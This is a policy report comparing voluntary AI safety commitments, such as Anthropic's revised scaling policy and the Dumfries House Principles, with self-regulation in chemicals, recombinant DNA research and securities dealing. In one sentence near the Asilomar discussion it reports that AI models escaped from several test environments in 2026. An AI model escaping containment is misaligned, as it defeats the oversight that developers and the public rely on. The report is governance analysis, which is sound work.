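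Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, blame the company for letting people believe that the commitment was firmer than it was. Since its second version, the policy had included an escape clause in a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent safeguards. They worry that Anthropic will now deploy models with unacceptable risks and that other companies will use the change in version 3 as an excuse. Still, they came to prefer the change to keeping a promise that Anthropic would not have followed. They also value Anthropic's new reports every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some used only internally, though Anthropic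 mostly decides what these reports disclose.

Supporters of voluntary commitments can point out that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy worked for more than two years. It led the company to develop better filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons, which it turned on in May 2025, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version. But Anthropic says it met these requirements at a reasonable cost, and it changed the policy before its models reached the levels at which the requirements might have become very expensive or impossible to meet, which is roughly what critics had predicted.

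Anthropic's second reason, the lack of federal action, is worrying for anyone relying on voluntary commitments until a law passes. A commitment that makes sense only if rivals must follow the same rule will probably weaken the longer the law takes. A legislature that delays because companies have made commitments may therefore find that they no longer hold.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute campaigns for stronger AI safety measures, but seven outside experts did the grading. They gave Anthropic the highest overall grade of nine companies, a C+. Anthropic received that grade in July, after making the most prominent retreat in February, so a good grade on one date is weak evidence that a company's commitments will last.

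The newest pledge gives outsiders even less to check. The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 came out of talks that King Charles began with AI leaders in September. In the ten principles, developers say they will build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keep humans in control, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. LaCasse calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signatories but writes that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes the companies only as participants and explains that the principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. The 2023 commitments, by contrast, were a first step toward law.

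### Lessons from the chemical industry

The chemical industry has a longer record with voluntary commitments. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and American chemical companies feared strict new laws. In 1989 their trade association adopted Responsible Care, a program that required members to follow codes of practice on pollution, safety and openness with the public. In its early years the program had no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

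Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the Responsible Care program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of the toxic emissions that large plants must report each year, to study emissions from 1987 to 1996 at more than 3,000 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and industry. Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than nonmembers. Heavier polluters were also more likely to join, which suggests that some companies joined for the reputation without doing the work.

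Plants in the program did, however, have fewer accidents than comparable plants outside it, according to a 2013 study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger. An accident can shut down a plant and kill its workers, so a company has its own reasons to prevent one, while neighbors bear much of the harm from pollution. If AI companies behave similarly, they may work harder to stop a model from damaging their own systems than to prevent dangers that fall mostly on other people.

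*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, examines when such promises change conduct, using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act. Some plants had promised the Environmental Protection Agency that they would audit themselves, under a policy that reduced penalties for self-reported violations. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if inspectors closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to keep it.

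These results suggest that voluntary commitments work better alongside a public inspector than in place of one. American AI companies have no inspector with a right of entry, and six of them signed the September 2026 accord a few months after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Short and Toffel's findings suggest that follow-through will be weak in these conditions. But AI differs from the chemical industry in ways that could help companies keep their commitments. There are only about a dozen frontier developers, journalists watch all of them, and many of their employees care about safety and might resign or speak out if the company broke a promise. Smaller chemical companies could neglect their promises while attracting much less attention.

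### What data would settle the question

Nobody can yet repeat King and Lenox's study for AI, because there is no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory. Chemical plants had to report the same quantities whether or not their owners had joined Responsible Care, and the reporting began before the program did. For AI, researchers would need a record of every developer's frontier models, including those from developers that signed nothing. It would include the dates and results of each promised test, the safeguards required by the company's framework, those in place at release, and any exceptions that managers allowed. Outside auditors would have to check the record, and companies would have to reconstruct what they did before July 2023 from their internal files.

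The most informative cases would be models that crossed a threshold when the company was in a hurry to release them. Suppose a company planned a release for 1 June, and on 20 May its testers found that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the company delayed until September to build the safeguards it had promised, supporters would have a good example of a company keeping a promise against its commercial interest. If it raised the threshold on 25 May and released on time, critics could point to a company that changed its commitment to avoid a delay. With only a dozen developers, we would probably learn more from a few well-documented cases like this than from average scores.

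Companies are unlikely to publish such records voluntarily. The chemical data existed because Congress had required it, so a disclosure law may be necessary just to find out whether stricter laws are needed. In the meantime, Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report listing what they have done to meet each part. For the six companies in the September 2026 accord, that report would be due at the end of March 2027.

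## Whether early self-restraint puts off legislation: recombinant DNA from 1974

If AI companies keep every promise they have made, that could prepare the way for a law, as supporters of a voluntary start expect, or remove the pressure for one, as supporters of a statutory regulator fear.

In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003), the economist Thomas Lyon compares two cases of self-restraint in other industries. Chemical companies adopted Responsible Care together, partly to head off new laws, and a former president of their trade association called it "the industry's franchise to operate". DuPont acted alone in 1988, when it volunteered to stop making chlorofluorocarbons by 1999 after new evidence that they were damaging the ozone layer. Two years later, governments amended an international treaty to phase them out by 2000. DuPont had shown that a phase-out was affordable, and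 it gained the most from the stricter rule because it led its rivals in developing substitutes. Companies that restrain themselves together may therefore be trying to avoid a law, but a company acting alone may want one that its rivals will find harder to obey.

### How companies can make a law not worth fighting for

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett explain how companies' good conduct can prevent a law even if nobody deceives the public. In their model, people have to inform themselves, organize and lobby to get a statute. Companies first choose how far to restrain themselves, and the public then decides whether to campaign for a statute. Companies can prevent the campaign by restraining themselves just enough that the improvement a statute would bring is no longer worth the effort.

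As a hypothetical example, suppose a strict statute would be worth $100 million to the public, and a campaign for it would cost $30 million and have an even chance of success. If companies do nothing, the campaign's expected benefit is $50 million, which is $20 million more than its cost, so the public campaigns. If companies instead take precautions worth $40 million, the statute would add only $60 million, and the campaign's expected benefit falls to $30 million, equal to its cost. With slightly better precautions, campaigning would lose money on average, so the public would not campaign.

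In this example both sides gain. The public gets $40 million of protection instead of a gamble worth $20 million. If each dollar of protection costs the companies 60 cents, they spend $24 million on precautions, whereas a campaign would have cost them $30 million on average, plus the cost of their own lobbying. Maxwell and colleagues also found evidence that companies respond to the threat of a law. Companies cut toxic emissions when membership in conservation groups, a rough measure of that threat, went up.

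The public does worse if the precautions are weaker than they look, or if companies drop them after the campaigners have gone home.

| What companies do | Does the public campaign? | What the public ends up with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Yes | $20 million on average |
| Take lasting precautions worth $40 million | No | $40 million |
| Take precautions that look worth $40 million but are worth $15 million | No | $15 million |
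| Cut their precautions from $40 million to $10 million, at a time when a new campaign would cost $60 million | No, since half of the $90 million gain is only $45 million | $10 million |

Lyon thinks the public is unlikely to lose, because dissatisfied activists can still use the political resources they have saved. Activists can save money, but a campaign also needs public attention, willing sponsors and people who know the subject, and these are hard to save. The outcome in the last row of the table is therefore a real danger for AI, particularly since several companies have already weakened their safety frameworks.

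Lyon is more critical of government-sponsored voluntary programs, like the White House accord. If companies expect such a program to follow the defeat of a bill, they have more reason to fight the bill.

Researchers have also tested whether voluntary programs reduce support for regulation. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, found that voters, environmental activists and government officials became less interested in strict regulation after being told about modest voluntary programs, especially when every company in the industry had joined. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, found much smaller effects in two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans. Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste made no significant difference to support for bottle deposit laws. Reading about Walmart's efforts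 to protect bees from certain insecticides raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. Participants thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, which was associated with more support, but they also thought the problem was already being solved, which was associated with less. When Kim and colleagues repeated part of the 2018 study, they found no effect in the full sample.

Good conduct therefore probably has little effect on what the public wants. It could still matter to legislators and lobbyists, whom Kim and colleagues did not study. The history of recombinant DNA is one way to examine whether it does.

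### The moratorium and Asilomar

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. By 1973 they could insert it into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in the human gut, and the bacterium would copy it. Some scientists worried that this might accidentally produce a new disease.

In July 1974 eleven scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter in *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards better or found ways to contain them. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself. The signers, several of whom did this kind of research,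 admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated". They wanted a public body to take over from the beginning, and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines.

Every laboratory observed the seven-month moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California and decided that most of the work could resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution. These ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating or smoking at work to working behind air locks and showering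 on the way out. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. Some experiments remained off limits, including any with DNA from highly dangerous germs.

The scientists at Asilomar called these guidelines "provisional" and the risk levels "interim assignments". They urged colleagues to follow the guidelines until national bodies had written codes of practice, but set no date for that change. Berg and colleagues also warned that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might later cause serious problems.

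Pressure for a law rose after Asilomar, which counts against the idea that early restraint reassures people. When experts stop their own research because they think it may be dangerous, they give everyone else a good reason to worry. Newspapers that had mostly ignored the subject ran frightening headlines, according to Time's *Doomsday*, and Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months after the conference. He complained that the scientists "were making public policy" and doing it in private (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017, *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*).

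### Whom the NIH guidelines bound

On 23 June 1976 NIH replaced the Asilomar recommendations with stricter guidelines of its own. They governed NIH's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors, and the National Institutes of Health (1976) only "expected" other laboratories to adopt them. Donald Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, explains that, as guidelines, they had less legal force than regulations. But NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its funding. By the end of the year other federal agencies had agreed to apply the same rules to the work they funded.

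Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, writes that the Asilomar agreements were by then "losing their hold on the scientists". He had some reason to stress this, because it helped justify releasing the guidelines before NIH had finished an environmental review. If he is right, even this unusually successful case of self-restraint was weakening after sixteen months, and it survived because NIH could cut off funds.

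Companies that paid for their own research had no federal duty to follow the NIH guidelines. Most chose to comply, according to Johnson (1982) in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, written for the Congressional Research Service. But the guidelines gave no federal official the right to inspect these companies' laboratories, so the government could not easily check whether they complied.

Unlike in AI, scientists ran the first phase of restraint and a public funding agency, NIH, ran the second, while the industry was still tiny. A scientist who waited seven months might lose a discovery to a rival, but an AI company that waits as long could lose billions of dollars, and no agency like NIH pays for most of its research.

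### Local rules and the bills of 1977 and 1978

Local governments acted before Congress did. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the mayor warned that something "could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein". Harvard and MIT agreed to halt work that needed the second-highest level of containment while a board of eight citizens studied the matter. In February 1977 the city council allowed the work to resume under an ordinance only slightly stricter than the NIH guidelines, Time reported. Five other towns passed rules, and so did Maryland and New York, according to Spivak and colleagues.

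The prospect of different rules in every town made many researchers want a federal law. A committee of federal agencies also concluded that only a statute could extend the guidelines to everyone. The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) found near-consensus that Congress would pass some kind of law. Fredrickson counts twelve bills in the 1977–78 Congress. Their proposals ranged from a complete moratorium to laboratory licenses, and fines in bills from this period went as high as $50,000.

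S. 1217 began as the administration's proposal, but Kennedy rewrote it to include an eleven-member national commission, with six members from outside biology. Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* reported that scientists who had wanted uniform rules that spring were now fighting the bill. By then, a number of those who had first raised the alarm believed the research was safe, according to Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories*. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reports that 137 participants in a scientific conference signed a letter to Congress against the bill in June 1977.

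Universities also lobbied for Congress to override local rules. Harvard withdrew its support from one House bill after an amendment softened the bill's language on federal standards. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported that Representative Harley Staggers then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement, but congressional staff found mistakes in it and Representative Paul Rogers developed an alternative.

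In 1978 Staggers and Rogers proposed a much simpler bill, H.R. 11192. Zimmerman, in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a paper for the House subcommittee that handled it, describes an interim measure with a two-year limit. It would have:

- applied the safety sections of the NIH guidelines to everyone, including companies
- let the government inspect laboratories, fine violators $5,000 and ask a court to stop dangerous work
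- let the health secretary exempt harmless experiments quickly, by order
- set up a commission to study what should come next.

Some people now want a similar approach for AI, in which a short statute makes existing voluntary standards binding while the government works out something better. Fredrickson personally called the recombinant DNA proposal "the most promising solution yet proposed". Committees in both houses approved their main bills, but neither reached a vote of the full chamber.

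Zimmerman blames the failure of the 1977 bills on the many amendments about procedure. According to Zimmerman, nobody in Congress disputed the safety standards themselves, which would have come from NIH. Senator Alan Cranston (1978) gave another explanation in an August 1978 letter to the biologist Joshua Lederberg, writing that experience with the research had made the complicated structure in the original Senate bill seem unnecessary. Cranston still thought Congress had to find a way to apply the NIH guidelines to private companies.

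The model explains part of this. A statute would have added little for most laboratories, since NIH's rules already bound them, and university lobbying made a statute more expensive to pass. But the model treats the size of the danger as fixed, whereas estimates of the danger from recombinant DNA fell sharply. In the invented example, suppose the public decides that the statute is worth $40 million instead of $100 million. Half of that is $20 million, less than the $30 million cost of a campaign, so the campaign ends even if companies take no precautions. The timing also fits this explanation better, since support for a law grew while scientists were restraining themselves and fell after they announced that the danger was small.

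The scientists who lowered the estimate also wanted to avoid the law, so they had an interest in the answer. But experts on infectious disease, whom the original authors had largely failed to consult, also thought it improbable that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could start an epidemic, and decades of routine work with that strain have supported their view.

### Looser guidelines and the Coordinated Framework

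NIH revised its guidelines in December 1978, after the bills had died. It exempted many experiments, relaxed the precautions for others and created a procedure for further changes. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which advised NIH on the rules, gained fourteen members, including six who were not biologists. According to Johnson, NIH relaxed the rules twice in 1980 and in July 1981 exempted research with the standard *E. coli* strain, which accounted for about 80% of studies.

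In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the moratorium letter, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary for everyone and abolishing the penalties. In February 1982 the RAC voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept the guidelines compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. They remained voluntary for companies, and the guidelines in the Federal Register (1994) still had a section called "Voluntary Compliance".

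The looser rules do not show why the bills failed. NIH would have relaxed them either if the danger had turned out to be small or if the threat of a statute had been the main reason for keeping them strict.

Companies eventually came under statutory regulators without a new statute. In December 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use their existing powers to extend the NIH guidelines to private research. In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided oversight among existing agencies. The FDA took food and drugs, the Department of Agriculture took crops and livestock, and the Environmental Protection Agency took pesticides and various microbes. The administration considered existing laws mostly sufficient. The framework gave regulators power over what companies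 sold, ten years after the NIH guidelines were issued, but created no general federal duty to follow the guidelines inside a company's laboratory.

The RAC gradually lost its role. It moved on to reviewing trials of gene therapy, in which doctors put new genes into patients, but the FDA also had to approve those trials. In July 1996 NIH proposed to abolish the committee (National Institutes of Health, *Recombinant DNA Research*, 1996). After objections, it kept a smaller committee that could advise on trials but no longer approve them. In 2019 NIH ended the reviews of individual trials, renamed the committee and gave it the broader job of advising on emerging biotechnology. An interim body can therefore lose its role once a statutory regulator does the same work, though here that took more than twenty years.

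### Britain makes notification a legal duty

Britain had much the same worries but put a legal duty on universities and companies alike. The government set up a Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group in 1976, and from August 1978 anyone planning this kind of work had to notify the group and the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. Ministers imposed this duty through regulations under the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, so they did not need a new act of Parliament. According to Fredrickson, the Americans wrote a long code, while the British preferred minimum rules that developed case by case.

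American officials had considered using an existing law, as Britain did. A law on communicable diseases already let the health secretary make and enforce rules, and Zimmerman reports that it would have worked legally. Officials rejected it because they feared setting a precedent for regulating other activities, so the United States needed a new statute to regulate the research.

In the model, Britain had a cheaper way to get a binding rule. If a campaign costs $10 million instead of $30 million, companies have to take precautions worth $80 million to prevent it, twice as much as at the higher cost. A government that already has suitable powers can therefore get either a rule or much better voluntary conduct. It also doesn't need a disaster to push a new law through, as the United States did with electricity and auditing.

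Britain kept the duty to notify while the rules around it changed. Officials relaxed the precautions as they learned more, and in 1984 a committee under the Health and Safety Executive replaced the advisory group.

### A success or a law avoided?

The National Library of Medicine considers the American approach a success. It says the guidelines prevented potential problems, left researchers a great deal of freedom and reassured the public, and that the danger turned out to be minimal. A less favorable reading is that a group of experts kept control of their own field, helped defeat every bill, and were lucky that the danger was small.

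The first reading is right about the outcome, since stricter federal law would probably have prevented little harm and some of the early bills would have slowed useful research. But the danger turned out to be small, so the good outcome is weak evidence that the arrangement could have handled a large one. If a company with no NIH grant had decided in 1979 to ignore the guidelines and grow a dangerous organism, NIH would have had no funding to withdraw.

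Avoiding a statute did not make the rules more flexible. Fredrickson writes that the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months, yet the revision took two and a half years, during which they were "practically frozen". H.R. 11192 would have let the health secretary exempt harmless experiments by order and would have expired after two years. The bill looks like a safeguard that would have imposed little burden, although opponents could reasonably have feared that Congress would replace it with something harsher.

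The four signs of entrenchment give different results for the two kinds of laboratory.

| Sign | Research with federal funding | Research that companies paid for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The date or trigger passes without a transfer | No: NIH replaced the Asilomar rules after sixteen months | Yes, informally: the expected law never came, though nobody had set a date |
| The original body keeps the final say | No: the director of NIH decided and the RAC advised | Yes: each company decided whether to comply |
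| The public authority lacks staff, access or money | Partly: NIH had experts but relied on local committees for much of the checking | Yes: NIH had no right to enter |
| The law requires or presumes the arrangement | Partly: the terms of federal funding required compliance | Only in places with their own rules, such as Cambridge |

The interim arrangement for funded research ended quickly because a public funding body took over and could overrule the scientists. Voluntary compliance became permanent for companies' laboratory work.

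### The fiftieth anniversary and AI

In February 2025 scientists, historians and others returned to Asilomar to discuss its lessons. One person told Michigan Public (2025) that the original conference had become a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in many ways. *Science* had described its 1974 letter as being about biohazards, but the 2025 agenda also covered biological weapons and AI, according to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*. The meeting produced 27 "entreaties" about governing biotechnology, which Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* presents as a reference for policymakers and the public.

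The anniversary also prompted sharp criticism. *Taking responsibility* argues that scientific self-regulation may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but has created distrust in the long run. This complaint differs from the one about a missing law, because even perfect safety rules would not satisfy people who think outsiders should have helped decide which risks were acceptable. Kennedy raised the same objection in 1975, and Fredrickson's public hearings and the new members of the RAC only partly answered it.

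Others still treat Asilomar as a model. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* draws on it to argue for shaping AI proactively. In April 2026 more than 100 experts, some from AI companies, met at the same conference center to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. The organizers then adopted principles based on the discussions. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) published them in June in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*.

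People who cite Asilomar as a precedent for AI are usually thinking of the scientists who paused and wrote rules. The companies of the late 1970s are a closer comparison, since they paid for their own research and complied voluntarily. Evidence of danger is also growing for AI, whereas biologists became less worried as they learned more. AI models escaped from several test environments in 2026, and the toughest bills in Congress came after the White House accord. As long as this continues, good conduct by AI companies probably won't end the demand for a law.

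That demand could still fade during a quiet year or two, and the DNA bills show how quickly this can happen. In January 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson III introduced a bill that would only have required companies outside the NIH guidelines to notify the health secretary of their genetic engineering work, much as British companies already had to notify their government. In 1977 it would have been among the mildest proposals in Congress. But by 1980 few people were still worried, and Congress took no action on it.

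## Why Britain replaced its financial self-regulators and the United States kept its own

The recombinant DNA bills failed before any statute had given an industry body powers of its own. People disagree about whether a legislature can take such powers back once a statute has granted them. Skeptics expect officials to lose skills they do not use and firms to grow attached to a regulator they help run. Optimists cite Britain, which between 1997 and 2001 closed the self-regulators that oversaw its investment firms and gave their powers to one statutory regulator.

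The United States started from a similar arrangement, in which private bodies wrote and enforced rules under a public supervisor. It also had a scandal in the 1990s but kept its self-regulator, now FINRA, which is the model for several proposed AI bodies. Neither country had promised a handover, so firms and officials had good reason to think the self-regulators were permanent. That makes this a hard test of whether oversight can move from industry to a statutory regulator.

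### An interim committee becomes the NASD

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges to regulate the brokers who traded on them, under the SEC's supervision. Many securities traded in the over-the-counter market, a network of mostly small dealers. This market had no self-regulator, so the act made the SEC responsible for it.

A New Deal law of 1933 invited each industry to draft a code of fair conduct, and about 2,200 securities dealers had approved theirs by the time the Supreme Court struck the law down in May 1935. The SEC Historical Society's *The FINRA Donation* reports that the SEC did not want the dealers to set up a permanent organization immediately. In September 1935 the two sides agreed instead on an interim committee to explore the options, after which the SEC could ask Congress for legislation.

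By the time a bill reached the Senate in January 1938, the committee had more than two years' experience. The SEC had drafted most of the bill, but an official in its trading division admitted that the agency lacked "detailed information" about dealers' practices and ought to hear from the industry before writing rules. The dealers used their greater knowledge to press for changes, such as language that would cover only willful violations.

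The Senate banking committee saw two ways to regulate the market. The SEC could open branch offices, hire many more people and regulate dealers in detail, or the dealers' own associations could do most of the regulating under SEC supervision. The committee called the second plan "distinctly preferable" because the first would cost a lot of public money and produce rigid rules, according to the history in the SEC's *Exemption for Certain Exchange Members* (2015). Congress adopted the second plan in June 1938 as the Maloney Act. In August 1939 the interim committee's successor registered with the SEC as the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD).

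The act's framers had expected several associations, perhaps one for each region. Only the NASD came forward, and for decades it had no rival, as the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience* recounts. Membership was voluntary in name, but members could trade with each other at wholesale prices while nonmembers had to pay retail. By the end of 1939, 2,616 firms had joined.

The SEC sometimes overruled the NASD. In 1942 it blocked a proposed minimum capital requirement for members because the act was supposed to let most dealers join. It paid less attention to how well the NASD checked its members. Volunteers ran much of the organization, and according to the SEC Historical Society, it did not have full-time examiners in every district until 1962. The NASD hired its first paid president in 1964, after an SEC study had criticized its reliance on committees.

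### The SEC regulates some brokers itself, then stops

In 1964 Congress gave dealers outside the NASD a choice between joining it and meeting the SEC's own standards for training and experience. From 1965 the SEC directly regulated those who stayed out, under a program called SECO ("SEC Only"). For eighteen years this small public program operated in the same market as the NASD, a large private regulator.

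Congress ended SECO in 1983. A House report supported self-regulation, partly because the NASD could use a broader and more effective range of punishments than the SEC. This reason is odd, since Congress had decided which punishments the SEC could use and could have added more. The change is one section of *Public Law 98-38* (1983), which also covers filing fees and officials' travel expenses. The House passed the bill on 17 May and the Senate on 25 May, and it became law on 6 June. Six months later it was illegal for a dealer to trade outside its own exchange without belonging to a registered association, and the NASD was the only one it could join.

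The law now required the industry body, which is one sign of entrenchment. The SEC kept inspectors and lawyers who could investigate any broker, but it lost the only program in which it handled all of the oversight itself.

The SEC has since sent more firms to FINRA, the NASD's private successor. In 2015 it proposed narrowing an old exemption that let some high-speed trading firms stay out of FINRA, and it listed overseeing these firms itself as an alternative. The final rule, the SEC's *Exemption for Certain Exchange Members* (2023), does not list that alternative. Sixty-four firms were outside FINRA in April 2023, and one of them accounted for $222 billion of off-exchange share trading that month, so the group was hardly too small to warrant direct oversight by a public regulator.

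### How FINRA makes a rule and punishes a broker

The Securities Acts Amendments of 1975 gave the SEC the same authority over all the self-regulators. FINRA's rules still go through the procedure that grew out of those amendments, with deadlines that Congress tightened in 2010.

1. FINRA's board approves the text, often after asking members and the public for comments, and files it with the SEC on 1 March.
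2. The SEC publishes the proposal on 15 March, and anyone can comment, usually for three weeks.
3. The SEC has 45 days from publication, until 29 April, to approve the rule, reject it or open formal proceedings. It can extend this to 90 days, until 13 June.
4. If it opens proceedings, it must decide by 11 September, or by 10 November with an extension.
5. If it misses the final deadline, the rule counts as approved.

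The SEC has to approve a rule that is consistent with the securities laws, even if it would prefer a stricter one. To rewrite FINRA's rules itself, it must use a separate procedure. The fifth step favors the industry body by letting its proposed rule take effect if the SEC doesn't act in time. This prevents a slow agency from paralyzing FINRA, but if Congress copied it for AI and put an agency as small as CAISI in charge, many of the industry's rules might take effect without anyone in government having studied them.

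The SEC can also approve changes very quickly. On 10 April 1996 the NASD filed a plan to divide its responsibilities between two subsidiaries, and the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Order Granting Temporary Accelerated Approval* (1996) is dated the next day. The two sides had presumably discussed the plan beforehand.

If FINRA's staff believe that a broker has lied to customers, they file a complaint. A panel, normally a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry, hears the case. The broker can appeal first to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court. The SEC can reduce or cancel a penalty but cannot increase it, and a customer who thinks the broker got off lightly cannot appeal. The procedure is therefore much better at correcting harsh decisions than lenient ones, and lenience was the NASD's problem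 in the 1990s.

### The missing eighths

The NASD both owned and regulated the Nasdaq stock market. Nasdaq dealers quoted one price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it, and they earned the difference. Prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks, dealers almost never quoted odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. The gap between the best buying and selling prices was therefore at least 25 cents, when it could have been 12.5. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $250 instead of $125. Christie and Schultz suggested that the dealers might be colluding without an explicit agreement.

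That autumn the SEC opened a formal inquiry, and its staff reviewed thousands of hours of traders' recorded phone calls. In its 1996 report, the SEC found that other dealers sometimes harassed or refused to trade with those who offered customers better prices. The NASD had known of evidence for the pricing custom by 1990 but had not investigated it properly. It had also been lax in enforcing rules that required dealers to honor their quotes and report trades on time.

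The SEC blamed the dealers' influence inside the NASD. In each district, a committee of members decided whom to admit, whom to charge and who was guilty. A review that the NASD had commissioned from Warren Rudman, a former senator, similarly described the committee with the most influence over Nasdaq's trading rules as "quite literally, a traders' committee".

The SEC censured the NASD but did not ask Congress to replace it. The NASD put regulation and the stock market into separate subsidiaries, gave people from outside the industry a majority on its board, and promised to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement and surveillance over five years. The SEC also accepted some responsibility for missing the problem. In 2007 it approved a merger between the NASD and the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms, to form FINRA.

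The 1996 reforms may not last. In November 2026, Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* reported that FINRA had asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold a majority on its board again. Three months earlier, SEC chairman Paul Atkins had suggested moving a different power towards the government. He was considering having the SEC oversee trading directly and scrapping the current version of a database that tracks trades across all exchanges, according to Law360's *SEC's Atkins Floats Takeover Of Key Market Surveillance Tool*.

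### How a threat makes a self-regulator stricter

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) offers an explanation for this kind of lenience. In its model, a self-regulator acts in its members' interest when it chooses how often to investigate them for cheating customers and how heavily to punish them. The members compete for customers, but they all gain if investigations are rare, because customers then have to offer them better terms to keep them honest. The self-regulator therefore investigates less often than customers would want.

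If the government can also investigate, the self-regulator checks its members more, but only enough to make government investigations unnecessary. Its members would face the extra checks either way and would rather have their own body run them.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the self-regulator can check a broker for $20,000. It checks the most suspicious brokers first, so each further check prevents less fraud. When it checks 5% of brokers a year, one more check would save customers $90,000. At 20% it would save them $60,000, and at 35% only $30,000. Customers would like the self-regulator to check 40% of brokers, where another check saves just the $20,000 it costs, but the self-regulator's members prefer 5%.

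| Cost of a government check | When the government would add its own checks | Share of brokers the self-regulator checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The government has no examiners | Never | 5% |
| $60,000 | If the self-regulator checks fewer than 20% | 20% |
| $30,000 | If the self-regulator checks fewer than 35% | 35% |

The government can therefore improve matters even if its examiners are slower and more expensive than the industry's. But because it never carries out a check in any of the three cases, a budget committee might conclude that its examiners have nothing to do and dismiss them. The self-regulator would then go back to checking 5%. Congress took some of this risk when it closed SECO, though the SEC could still bring cases against the NASD's members.

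*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* tested the model in an experiment and confirmed its predictions. Real agencies have a harder task because they must first notice that the self-regulator is being lenient. The SEC opened its inquiry four years after the NASD had learned of the pricing custom, and after two outside economists, several lawsuits and a run of newspaper stories had drawn attention to the problem. Once the SEC investigated, the NASD quickly found money for more staff, much as the model predicts.

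Stricter self-regulation may also have a drawback for customers. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) shows that a self-regulator's investigations can replace a punishment that customers would otherwise impose themselves, such as leaving a broker whose results look suspicious.

### Britain's two tiers and their failures

Britain built its system much later. The Financial Services Act 1986 required investment firms to obtain authorization, which most did by joining an SRO for their line of business. The Securities and Investments Board (SIB), a private company funded by the industry, oversaw the SROs using powers delegated by ministers. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1985), the minister Norman Tebbit had defended a plan for the government and the Governor of the Bank of England to share the appointment of the SIB's members. Five SROs were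 operating when the system took effect in 1988, and mergers had reduced them to three by 1997.

The worst failure under this system concerned pensions. From 1988, salespeople earning commission persuaded many people to leave or not join good employer pension schemes and to buy personal pensions instead. The media owner Robert Maxwell also took hundreds of millions of pounds from his companies' pension funds, even though the firm that managed much of the money belonged to a self-regulating organisation (SRO).

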